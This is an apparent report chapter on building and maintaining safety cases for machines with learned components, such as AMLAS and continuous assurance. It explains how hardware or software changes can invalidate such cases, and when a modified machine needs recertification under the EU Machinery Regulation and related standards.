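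A safety case consists of claims, arguments that break large claims into smaller ones, evidence for the smallest claims, and context such as the documents a claim refers to. Many engineers draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give a small example. The main claim is that a device always reaches a safe state after an alarm, and the argument is that engineers confirmed this with a model checker. Three smaller claims support it:

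- the formula given to the model checker expresses the main claim correctly
- the model checker found no violation
- a successful check really does rule out violations

The model checker's output is evidence for the second claim only. The other two rely on expert judgement.

An argument can also fail when all its smaller claims are true. Murphy and colleagues describe a template for proving that a property holds across a set by dividing the set into subsets, which works only if the subsets cover the whole set. Suppose engineers have shown that a saw stops in time with blades of 1 to 1.5 kg and with blades of 1.5 to 2 kg. If the workshop starts using a 3 kg blade, both claims are still true, but they no longer show that the saw stops in time with every blade in use.

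### How the case for a network depends on the case for the machine

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides engineers in building a safety case for a learned component while they develop it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The table shows the six stages of AMLAS.

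| Stage | What the engineers do | What they need from the system level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Assign safety requirements to the component | The machine's safety requirements, architecture and environment |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable properties of the network | Architecture and environment |
| 3. Data | Collect separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The conditions and sensor positions that the data must represent |
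| 4. Learning | Train the network and test it internally | Nothing new |
| 5. Verification | Test the network or prove properties of it, independently of the developers | Valid assumptions about the machine, and a realistic test platform |
| 6. Deployment | Install the network and test the complete machine | The safety requirements, architecture and environment again, plus operating scenarios |

In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car's detector must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 m away. In stage 2, this requirement becomes properties that engineers can measure in images. For instance, the box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

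Hawkins and colleagues don't explain why they chose 50 m, but it could be the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at 20 m/s that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 + 40 = 50 m to stop. With weaker brakes that slow it at only 4 m/s², it needs 60 m. A pedestrian 60 m away appears a sixth smaller in the picture than one 50 m away, and nobody has verified the network for such pictures.

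The component's safety case would not reveal this problem, because it includes an explicit assumption that the requirements assigned to the component are correct. The evidence for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole machine.

Changing other software can matter as much as changing the brakes. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector that is right in 80% of pictures, and a system that compensates by taking the majority result from several pictures. If errors are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. If an update cuts the number of pictures to three so that the robot reacts sooner, this falls to 90%.

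Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat stage 6 whenever they update the component. For changes elsewhere in the machine, the method relies mainly on monitoring. Engineers must identify the key assumptions about the machine and its environment, check them throughout operation and limit the risk if one fails. For example, a car whose detector works only in daylight measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. The guidance does not develop the argument that a formal proof's assumptions are valid, although a change of actuators would affect that argument most.

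### An extension for controllers that learn by trial and error

AMLAS was written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. A network trained this way generates its own data by acting, so stage 3 produces plans for training, internal tests and verification instead of fixed data sets. The log of faulty behaviour in stage 6 has to cover sequences of actions, because a single action often cannot be judged safe or unsafe on its own.

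The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. It must reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The vehicle appeared to meet all three in the developers' 1,000 test runs. The verification team then added 250 runs that started close to the obstacle.

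| Measure | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and advise returning to stage 3. Even the developers' result was weaker evidence than it appeared, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score at least 60.2% in more than one out of five such tests. The second requirement, as written, sets a limit for every mission, but the test results are only averages.

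This vehicle's safety case is more sensitive to downstream changes than the pedestrian detector's. The detector's requirements are about pictures, so its test results remain true after a change of motors, even if the requirements are no longer the right ones. The vehicle's network controls all movement, and its requirements are about the behaviour of the whole vehicle. If new motors turned the wheels at half the speed for the same command, and the vehicle still followed the same paths, its average time in unsafe zones would double to about 32 steps, which would break the second requirement. The network receives only distances to surrounding objects, so it cannot detect that the vehicle has become slower.

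### Continuous assurance for an inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that updates the safety case throughout a robot's life, with one phase each for design, operation and later changes.

The example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes a warning level and stops it at a critical level. The robot also abandons its mission if the battery runs low. The scenario exists only as a model, and the model has no learned component.

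In the design phase, engineers describe the robot in two formal models. They use the first to check logic, such as whether the safety controller always sets the right speed for each radiation reading and ignores the operator's commands once the robot has slowed or stopped. The model checker confirmed that the controller never gets stuck and always responds to the same events in the same way. The second model adds probabilities. It assigns each move a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone, so a four-move mission has at most a 0.99⁴, or about 96%, chance of success.

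Engineers then label the claims in the safety case. A label can give the assumption a claim relies on, the monitor that checks it, or the estimated cost of producing the evidence again.

During operation, one kind of monitor would check assumptions about sensors and control. Another would track a confidence score for each claim, like the scores for the underwater vehicle. If an assumption failed or the score fell below a threshold such as 0.95, the claim would be marked as reopened.

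After an update, engineers would collect the changes to the models, the monitor logs, any incident reports and the reopened claims. They would use these to sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. For each invalid or uncertain claim, they would choose a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, prioritizing by cost and importance to safety. A claim closes again when it has new evidence.

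So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design phase. Their tool, PRISM2GSN, reruns the probabilistic model checker and writes a new argument with one claim for each property checked. Engineers still have to add the labels and link the results of the logic checks by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the monitors, the sorting of claims after a change, and learned components to future work.

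The tool could also miss a change to the hardware. The modelled robot starts with a full battery, uses 20% of it per move at full speed, and aborts if less than 30% remains before a move. At full speed, it starts its fourth and last move with 40% left. If a heavier sensor raised consumption to 25% per move, it would have only 25% left before that move, and every mission at full speed would fail. The consumption figure is in the model file, but the tool, as described, responds when someone saves the separate file of properties, so an engineer who edited only the model would still have the old argument.

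The generated arguments also lack two claims that appear in the example from Murphy and colleagues: that each formula means what it should, and that the check justifies the conclusion. Either claim can be false. One formula in the inspection study is meant to show that warning-level radiation always makes the robot slow down. As printed, it requires every mission to encounter such radiation, but most missions in the model never do. In Imrie and colleagues' printed formulas, the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are mixed up, so one formula requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. Their reported results suggest a misprint, but a tool that copied the formula into a safety case would also copy the error.

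### New motors for a cutting robot

Suppose the surgical robot with the speed filter now has a network that locates the tumour in camera pictures. The main claim is that the blade never cuts into the tumour. The forbidden circle extends 2.5 mm beyond the tumour's edge to allow 2 mm for the network's error and 0.5 mm for tissue movement. The filter's constant α is 2 per second. A technician then replaces the motors, whose response rate λ was 10 per second, with motors whose λ is 4 per second.

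| Claim | Evidence | After the motor change |
|---|---|---|
| The network places the tumour's centre within 2 mm | Tests on labelled pictures | Stands |
| The filter's commands obey the speed condition | Proof for any positive α | Stands |
| The stop button halts the blade within 1 mm | Tests with the old motors | Recheck |
| The list of possible motor faults is complete | Expert review | Recheck |
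| The motors' λ is at least 8 per second | Measurement of the old motors | Rewrite |
| A tumour drifting at 1 mm/s lets the blade at most 0.5 mm past the boundary | Calculation | Stands for now |

The engineers can't sort all of these claims just by reading the argument; they also have to measure λ. If λ had been 9 per second, the claim about the motors would have needed only new evidence. But λ is 4, so the claim is false and the slower motors could carry the blade across the boundary. If the engineers keep these motors, they can lower α to 1 and rewrite the claim to require a λ of at least 4.

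This repair also affects a claim unrelated to the motors. With α halved, a drifting tumour brings the blade 1 mm past the boundary instead of 0.5 mm. Adding the network's error gives 3 mm, more than the 2.5 mm available. The engineers have to either enlarge the forbidden circle, which means cutting away more healthy tissue, or show that the network's error is at most 1.5 mm. They can check that bound against stored outputs from the old tests, as with the taxiing aircraft.

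The claim about the network was true throughout, but it no longer supports the main claim. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, distinguish a component's accuracy from its safety for this reason. In one of their examples, a network correctly measures the distance to a lane marking that road workers have replaced with another. They derive the largest safe error from the needs of the whole system. In the cutting robot, the motor change and its repair reduced the largest safe error from 2 mm to 1.5 mm.

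### False alarms and missed dependencies

Sorting claims in this way is called change-impact analysis. It can raise a false alarm by reopening a claim that still holds, which wastes work. It can also miss a dependency, leaving a claim that no longer holds in a safety case that appears up to date.

For the cutting robot, a tool that reopened every claim mentioning the motors would find the claims about response rate, the stop button and motor faults, but miss the one about drifting tissue. A more cautious tool could reopen everything that relies on the description of the machine. In a case built with AMLAS, that description is context for the component's top claim, so the tool might reopen the whole case and make the engineers repeat the picture tests. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, a 2021 literature review by Cârlan and colleagues found that existing analyses tend to be too pessimistic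 and that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone.

Recording dependencies more precisely would reduce both kinds of error. If the claim about drift listed α as context, a second analysis after the change to α would find that claim. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis after each repair until a repair causes no further changes. They would still miss any dependency that nobody recorded.

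Keeping a safety case valid takes more work when a manufacturer sells many versions of a robot. Ten optional features allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, too many for separate safety cases. Murphy and colleagues study such families of products, called product lines. They build one safety case for the whole family and mark which parts apply to which versions. For the cutting robot, the safety case would list two values for the largest permitted α, 2.5 with the original motors and 1 with the slower ones. The claim "α = 2 is within the limit" would be true only for the version with the original motors.

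To analyse the family in one step, they adapt an analysis f for single products into a version f↑ for product lines. The adapted version is correct if, for every product line x and every permitted combination of features c,

f↑(x)|c = f(x|c),

where "|c" means picking out the version with those features. Analysing the whole family and then picking out one robot must give the same result as analysing that robot alone. Murphy and colleagues extend this to change-impact analysis and demonstrate it on a product line of medical devices.

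The equation guarantees that analyzing all versions together adds no false alarms and misses no dependencies that the single-product analysis would have found. It also means that any mistake in the single-product analysis carries over to the family, so if the analysis for one robot omits the effect of α on drifting tissue, the analysis for 1,024 robots does too.

### Can an argument for safety be trusted?

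Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks regulators should not certify systems on the basis of safety cases. In her talk slides, *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she objects that people can always find an argument and evidence that something is safe, whether or not it is. She attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a goal one has already set. She also says that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, and that the investigation into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, held their use primarily responsible.

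An update makes this bias harder to resist. The engineers already have a finished argument, the machine has been working, and every claim they reopen delays the machine's return to service. They can mark a claim as valid in a moment, but may need weeks to show that it is invalid.

Defenders of safety cases can point to protections in the method. AMLAS requires independent verification, and Imrie and colleagues withhold the verification plan from the developers. In their example, the runs that started near the obstacle exposed a weakness that the developers' tests had missed. Model checkers also report violations regardless of what their users hope to find. But people still choose the tests and write the formulas, and reviewers who looked only at the results would have missed both misprinted formulas.

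Leveson instead starts with the ways a system could cause harm. Her method, STPA, examines how the parts of a system control one another and identifies which commands would be dangerous. She reports that STPA revealed so many ways a US missile defence system could launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. Many of these accidental launches could happen with every component working as intended.

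This method could improve a safety case without replacing it. AMLAS already requires a hazard analysis of the whole system as input, and engineers could use STPA for that. But the bias would remain if they then treated the hazard list as settled. After an update, they could mark every claim as uncertain and require a written reason for each one they leave unchanged. For the cutting robot, one such reason is that the filter's proof holds for any positive α. It would have been wrong to reason that the tissue has nothing to do with the motors. This approach produces more false alarms, but engineers could resolve most in a sentence.

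None of this answers Leveson's point about missing evidence. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, acknowledges a similar gap in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, where it still considered the theoretical justification for its objectives much stronger than the practical one after several projects had used them. A direct test would give engineers safety cases for modified machines with known faults and count how many of the faults they find with and without the argument.

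### Current practice

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists safety cases among the established techniques for checking such systems, and cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of how to develop one. It also lists a record of all changes, including maintenance, as part of a safety assessment's documentation. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US emphasised in a joint 2024 report that safety documentation must change with the system.

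The National Academies say the usual methods of checking software may not be enough for learned components, and they expect monitoring during operation to become more important. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. In one of their examples, a robot's success rate at grasping objects drops drastically when the shape of its gripper changes.

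Updates to these components will also be routine. Robots in open environments encounter objects missing from their training data, so the National Academies call for a continuous cycle of detecting such objects, collecting data and retraining. Each round changes the component, and often other software, so engineers who follow AMLAS would have to repeat at least stage 6 every time.

Detectors for unfamiliar situations may miss some changes. The National Academies point out that a network may not recognise something as new if it differs in a way that never varied in the training data. They add that engineers cannot check before deployment whether the training data varied in every way that matters. If every training run used the same motors, the detector might not react to a switch to slower motors, but a maintenance log would show the replacement the same day.

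## When a modified machine must be certified again

After a technician fits new motors, the owner needs to know whether the machine may return to work under its old certificate. For industrial machines in Europe, the main rules will be in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a web page from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health (BAuA), confirms the date and notes that there is no transitional period. Dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market before that date under the old directive.

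The Regulation covers most machines that have a drive and moving parts, which would include the driverless bulldozers at Wilpinjong if they worked in Europe. It excludes cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules, and machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories. The battery-milling robot would therefore be covered only when someone used a version of it in a recycling plant.

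Before selling a machine or putting it into service, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, write technical documentation, show that it meets the safety requirements in Annex III and attach the CE marking. Manufacturers of most machines do all of this themselves, but for some categories a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) has to take part. After a "substantial modification", someone has to repeat the process.

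### What makes a modification substantial

Under Article 3, a modification is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It changes the machine by physical or digital means, so a software update can count.
- It takes place after the machine's first sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
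- This requires either guards or protective devices that make it necessary to change the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A guard is a physical barrier. A protective device is any other device that reduces risk, such as a light curtain that stops a machine when someone reaches through it. Adding a light curtain to an otherwise unchanged machine is not a substantial modification if the addition doesn't increase any risk.

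In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, the European Union describes a modification as substantial when it requires "new significant protective measures". That sounds broader than the article, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it. The recitals also exclude repairs and maintenance that do not affect the machine's compliance with the safety requirements. Motors that respond more slowly than the originals could affect compliance, even if a technician fits them as a repair.

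It is less clear what a manufacturer must do to foresee a change. According to the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees. A manufacturer might write only that it will update the detection network every year, or it might specify how many people a new version may miss and at what distance. If the yearly schedule were enough, manufacturers could exempt almost any update in advance. It would make more sense to exempt only changes whose risks the manufacturer has assessed, but the Regulation doesn't include this limit.

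The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation that will not be legally binding. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes "slow progress" on substantial modification after two meetings. By 11 November 2026, the Commission had released four chapters, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells CE-marking software. The chapters cover cybersecurity, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines, but not substantial modification.

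### Who becomes the manufacturer

Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine legally becomes its manufacturer. They must assess the machine, declare on their "sole responsibility" that it complies, and keep the documentation for at least ten years. People who modify their own machines for private use are exempt.

The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who installs a new detection network before selling a machine could therefore become its manufacturer, while a factory that installs the same network in its own machine might not.

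If an owner hires a contractor to modify a machine, the Regulation does not specify which of them "carries out" the modification. They can agree in writing who will do the assessment, but the authorities might not accept their agreement.

The new manufacturer is responsible for the whole machine, including parts it did not modify. Article 10 requires the original manufacturer to keep its technical documentation available to the authorities, but gives later modifiers no right to see it. A factory that fits a heavier cutting head might have to vouch for a detection network without knowing what data its developers used to train it.

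The rules are less strict for assemblies, which are groups of machines that work as one. Under the recitals, the modifier does not have to repeat tests and documentation for machines in the assembly that the change does not affect. This is close to compositional assurance, since old evidence remains valid for the unaffected parts. But the modifier must first show which machines are unaffected through a risk assessment. The modifier can miss a dependency in that assessment, just as engineers can when they update a safety case.

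The definition has no age limit, so it appears to cover machines from before 2027. Someone who substantially modifies a 2015 machine in 2028 would then have to bring it up to the current requirements.

### Learned components that need an outside assessment

Part A of Annex I lists the products for which the manufacturer must involve a notified body. It includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body has to assess only those systems. The body can examine a representative specimen, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check an individual machine.

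A network that only steers a machine is not covered, because it does not ensure a safety function. In the heavy vehicle with two supervising layers, the hand-written layers and the fallback controller would ensure the safety functions, so the manufacturer could retrain the driving network without an outside assessment of it. This gives manufacturers a reason to build a conventional monitor around a network, which is often good engineering. However, Terrosi and colleagues found that retraining a network can make an unchanged monitor less effective, and a notified body that assesses only learned safety functions would not check for this.

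The main uncertainty is whether "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define, covers networks that stop learning before delivery. Most of the networks in the earlier cases are of this kind, since engineers train them and fix their parameters before installing them. The recitals exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that programmers have written only to carry out certain automated functions. A fixed network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. The recitals also justify the outside assessment partly by the systems' dependence on data and their opacity, which both apply to a fixed network.

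For a network that detects people, the difference matters most when the manufacturer builds it into the machine.

| Is the detector self-evolving? | Sold separately | Built into the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Notified body | Notified body, for the detector only |
| No | Notified body, unless the detector follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements | Usually the manufacturer's own assessment |

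The standards in the table are either harmonised standards, which the Commission has to list in the EU's Official Journal, or substitutes that it adopts itself. Until suitable ones are available, anyone who sells a detector separately needs a notified body, whether or not the detector is self-evolving.

The guide could clarify what "self-evolving" means, but IBF Solutions reports that its text on AI safety functions had not been fully approved by October 2026. Several industry associations had asked the Commission to postpone the outside assessment until at least 24 months after the guide settles the subject. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed this. Manufacturers can reasonably complain that they do not know which products the rule covers. But a postponement would also have exempted systems that continue to learn during use, which the rule clearly covers.

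### The 2026 amendments to the AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the EU's AI Act apply directly. Under the earlier rules, manufacturers of machines with high-risk AI would have had to meet the AI Act's technical requirements as well as those for machinery. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European rules on workplace safety, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

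The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Outside assessment of learned safety components still begins in January 2027, because the omnibus does not postpone it. Notified bodies may therefore have to assess these components without the new AI requirements in place for up to 18 months.

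In the meantime, Annex III contains some relevant rules. A self-evolving control system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

The AI Act has a clearer rule about planned changes. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. That rule is in Article 43, which the Commission is not required to carry over to machinery. Adding it would help clarify how specifically a manufacturer must foresee a change.

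### An owner fits a heavier cutting head

Suppose the 12 mm gap protects an operator's hand, and a factory fits the heavier blade from the first section, which doubles the stopping distance from 9 mm to 18 mm. If the manufacturer planned for blades of this mass, the change is not substantial. Otherwise, whether it is substantial depends on what must be done about the added risk.

| Necessary measure | Substantial modification? | Reason |
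|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit from 0.3 to 0.21 m/s | Probably not | A speed limit is not a guard and does not make the machine more stable or stronger |
| Add a fixed fence | No | A fence is a guard, but the safety control system stays the same |
| Add a light curtain that stops the blade | Yes, if its signal requires a change to the safety control system | The light curtain is a protective device |
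| Reinforce the frame | Yes | The frame needs additional strength |

Two of these answers are debatable. A speed limit in software is arguably a protective device, since the Regulation accepts software as a safety component. It is also unclear whether connecting a light curtain to a spare input on the safety controller changes the control system.

Often, several measures would work. Annex III requires manufacturers to eliminate or minimise risks through design before adding protective measures, so it favours the lower speed. The factory could then reasonably conclude that the machine needs no new certificate, even though the old stopping-distance guarantee no longer holds. EU rules on work equipment still require employers to keep the machine safe.

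The definition leaves a wider gap for learned controllers. If developers trained a controller only with blades of 1 to 2 kg and the factory fits a 3 kg blade, the controller may need new tests or retraining. Because neither is a guard, a protective device or a measure for stability or strength, needing them wouldn't by itself make the change substantial under the definition, however unreliable the controller had become.

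If the change is substantial and the machine has a built-in, self-evolving detector for people, the factory may also need to involve a notified body, even though the detector has not changed. A literal reading of the Regulation requires this because the machine still belongs to a category in Part A. The recitals relax this requirement if the detector has already been assessed as a separate product.

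A cutting head can also be a separate product. Under the Regulation, a device that gives a machine a new function is "interchangeable equipment" and needs its own CE marking, unless it is a tool. A saw blade is clearly a tool, but a powered head that turns a milling machine into a water-jet cutter probably isn't.

### A supplier retrains the network that detects people

Suppose a retrained detector recognises people better in rain but misses more people who are crouching. Every new machine with this detector must meet the safety requirements when the manufacturer sells it. If a notified body examined the old design, the usual EU procedure requires the manufacturer to report changes that could affect compliance.

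For machines already in use, the update is not a substantial modification if the machine's manufacturer foresaw it. An unforeseen update can also fall outside the definition, even though it increases the risk to people who crouch. The obvious remedy is to restore the old network or train a better one, and the definition covers neither. If the factory instead has to add a laser scanner and connect it to the safety controller, the modification is substantial.

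The supplier may have obligations too. Safety software that a company sells separately is a product, and if it is self-evolving, it needs an outside assessment. But the Regulation defines "placing on the market" as the first time a product is made available, and it does not specify whether a retrained version that existing customers download is a new product or an update to the old one.

The change should be recorded even if the machine doesn't need a new certificate. The machine must identify the software that it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of modifications. Its control system must also allow a log of new versions of safety software to be kept for five years after each upload. Authorities can request this log to check compliance. They could use it to find out which network was running on the day of an accident, but they would need test results to learn how often that network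 misses people who crouch.

### The site changes the machines nearby

Annex III requires manufacturers to consider interactions between machines that people arrange and control as one assembly. Suppose a robot and a conveyor form such an assembly, and the factory replaces the conveyor with one that delivers parts twice as fast. This modifies the assembly, so the factory has to check whether the robot is still safe, even if the robot itself has not changed. If the modification is substantial but affects only the robot's safety, the factory takes on the manufacturer's obligations only for the robot.

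Machines that only work near each other do not form an assembly. Wilpinjong switched to a smaller excavator, whose lower cab made a collision with a bulldozer more dangerous. Nobody modified the bulldozers, so their certificates would have remained valid under the EU's definition. Only the site's own change control could have identified the added risk.

The proximity system that the mine installed after the collision is harder to classify. The excavator now sends data to the bulldozers, and the machines arguably work towards the same end, clearing rock from the coal. But a person still drives the excavator independently, so it is doubtful that the machines "function as an integral whole". If they do, replacing the excavator modifies the assembly; otherwise, the mine can replace it without having to certify the bulldozers again.

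### Reusing evidence in aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities approve complete products such as aircraft and engines, but they allow manufacturers to reuse evidence about the parts. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 20-148, from 2004, covers this reuse for software. Once a developer's component has been accepted in one approval project, later applicants can claim credit for the same evidence. The developer must document the component's interfaces and limitations, and the company that installs it must show that the new system complies with them. Installing the software in an aircraft still requires further approval.

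DO-297, a 2005 guidance document from the standards organisation RTCA, extends this approach to the shared computers described in the first section. Engineers obtain acceptance for a computing module, then for the programs that run on it, then for the complete computer system, and finally for its installation in the aircraft. The document treats later changes and reuse as separate tasks. If a new processor gives a program the same memory, timing and protection from other programs, engineers can keep much of the evidence about that program.

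US aviation rules also have a broader test for changes. A change to an approved design is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major. Under this test, a change of part that doubled a machine's stopping distance would be hard to call minor, whether the remedy was a barrier or a lower speed.

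The car safety standard ISO 26262 describes a "safety element out of context", meaning a part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier writes down the requirements and conditions it assumes, and the carmaker must then confirm that they hold in its vehicle. If they do not, one of the companies has to change its product or show that the difference is harmless. This is a contract in the sense used earlier. If a carmaker put the pedestrian detector from the previous section in a car that cannot stop within 50 m, it would discover the mismatch when it checked the assumptions, before selling the car.

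Under this approach, the cutting machine's documentation would state that the brake must slow the blade at 5 m/s² or more, so the factory would know that fitting the heavier blade had broken this assumption. Machinery manufacturers can already include such figures in their instructions, which would also make it easier to determine later which changes they had foreseen.

### Standards for learned components

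The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself in Part 1 and complete applications, including the tool and the surrounding cell, in Part 2. Similarly, EU law usually treats a bare robot arm as "partly completed machinery", because it cannot do a specific job without a tool and a program. The company that adds these becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine. However, ISO 10218 does not provide a complete method for showing that a neural network is safe.

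ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can handle the first with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods. No known methods are sufficient for the third. A manufacturer cannot certify a product against TR 5469 because it is a technical report and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

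SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for aircraft products that contain machine learning. They planned to start with networks that engineers train before installation and then leave unchanged. The status of such networks under the Machinery Regulation is uncertain. The omnibus also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's main technical requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components.
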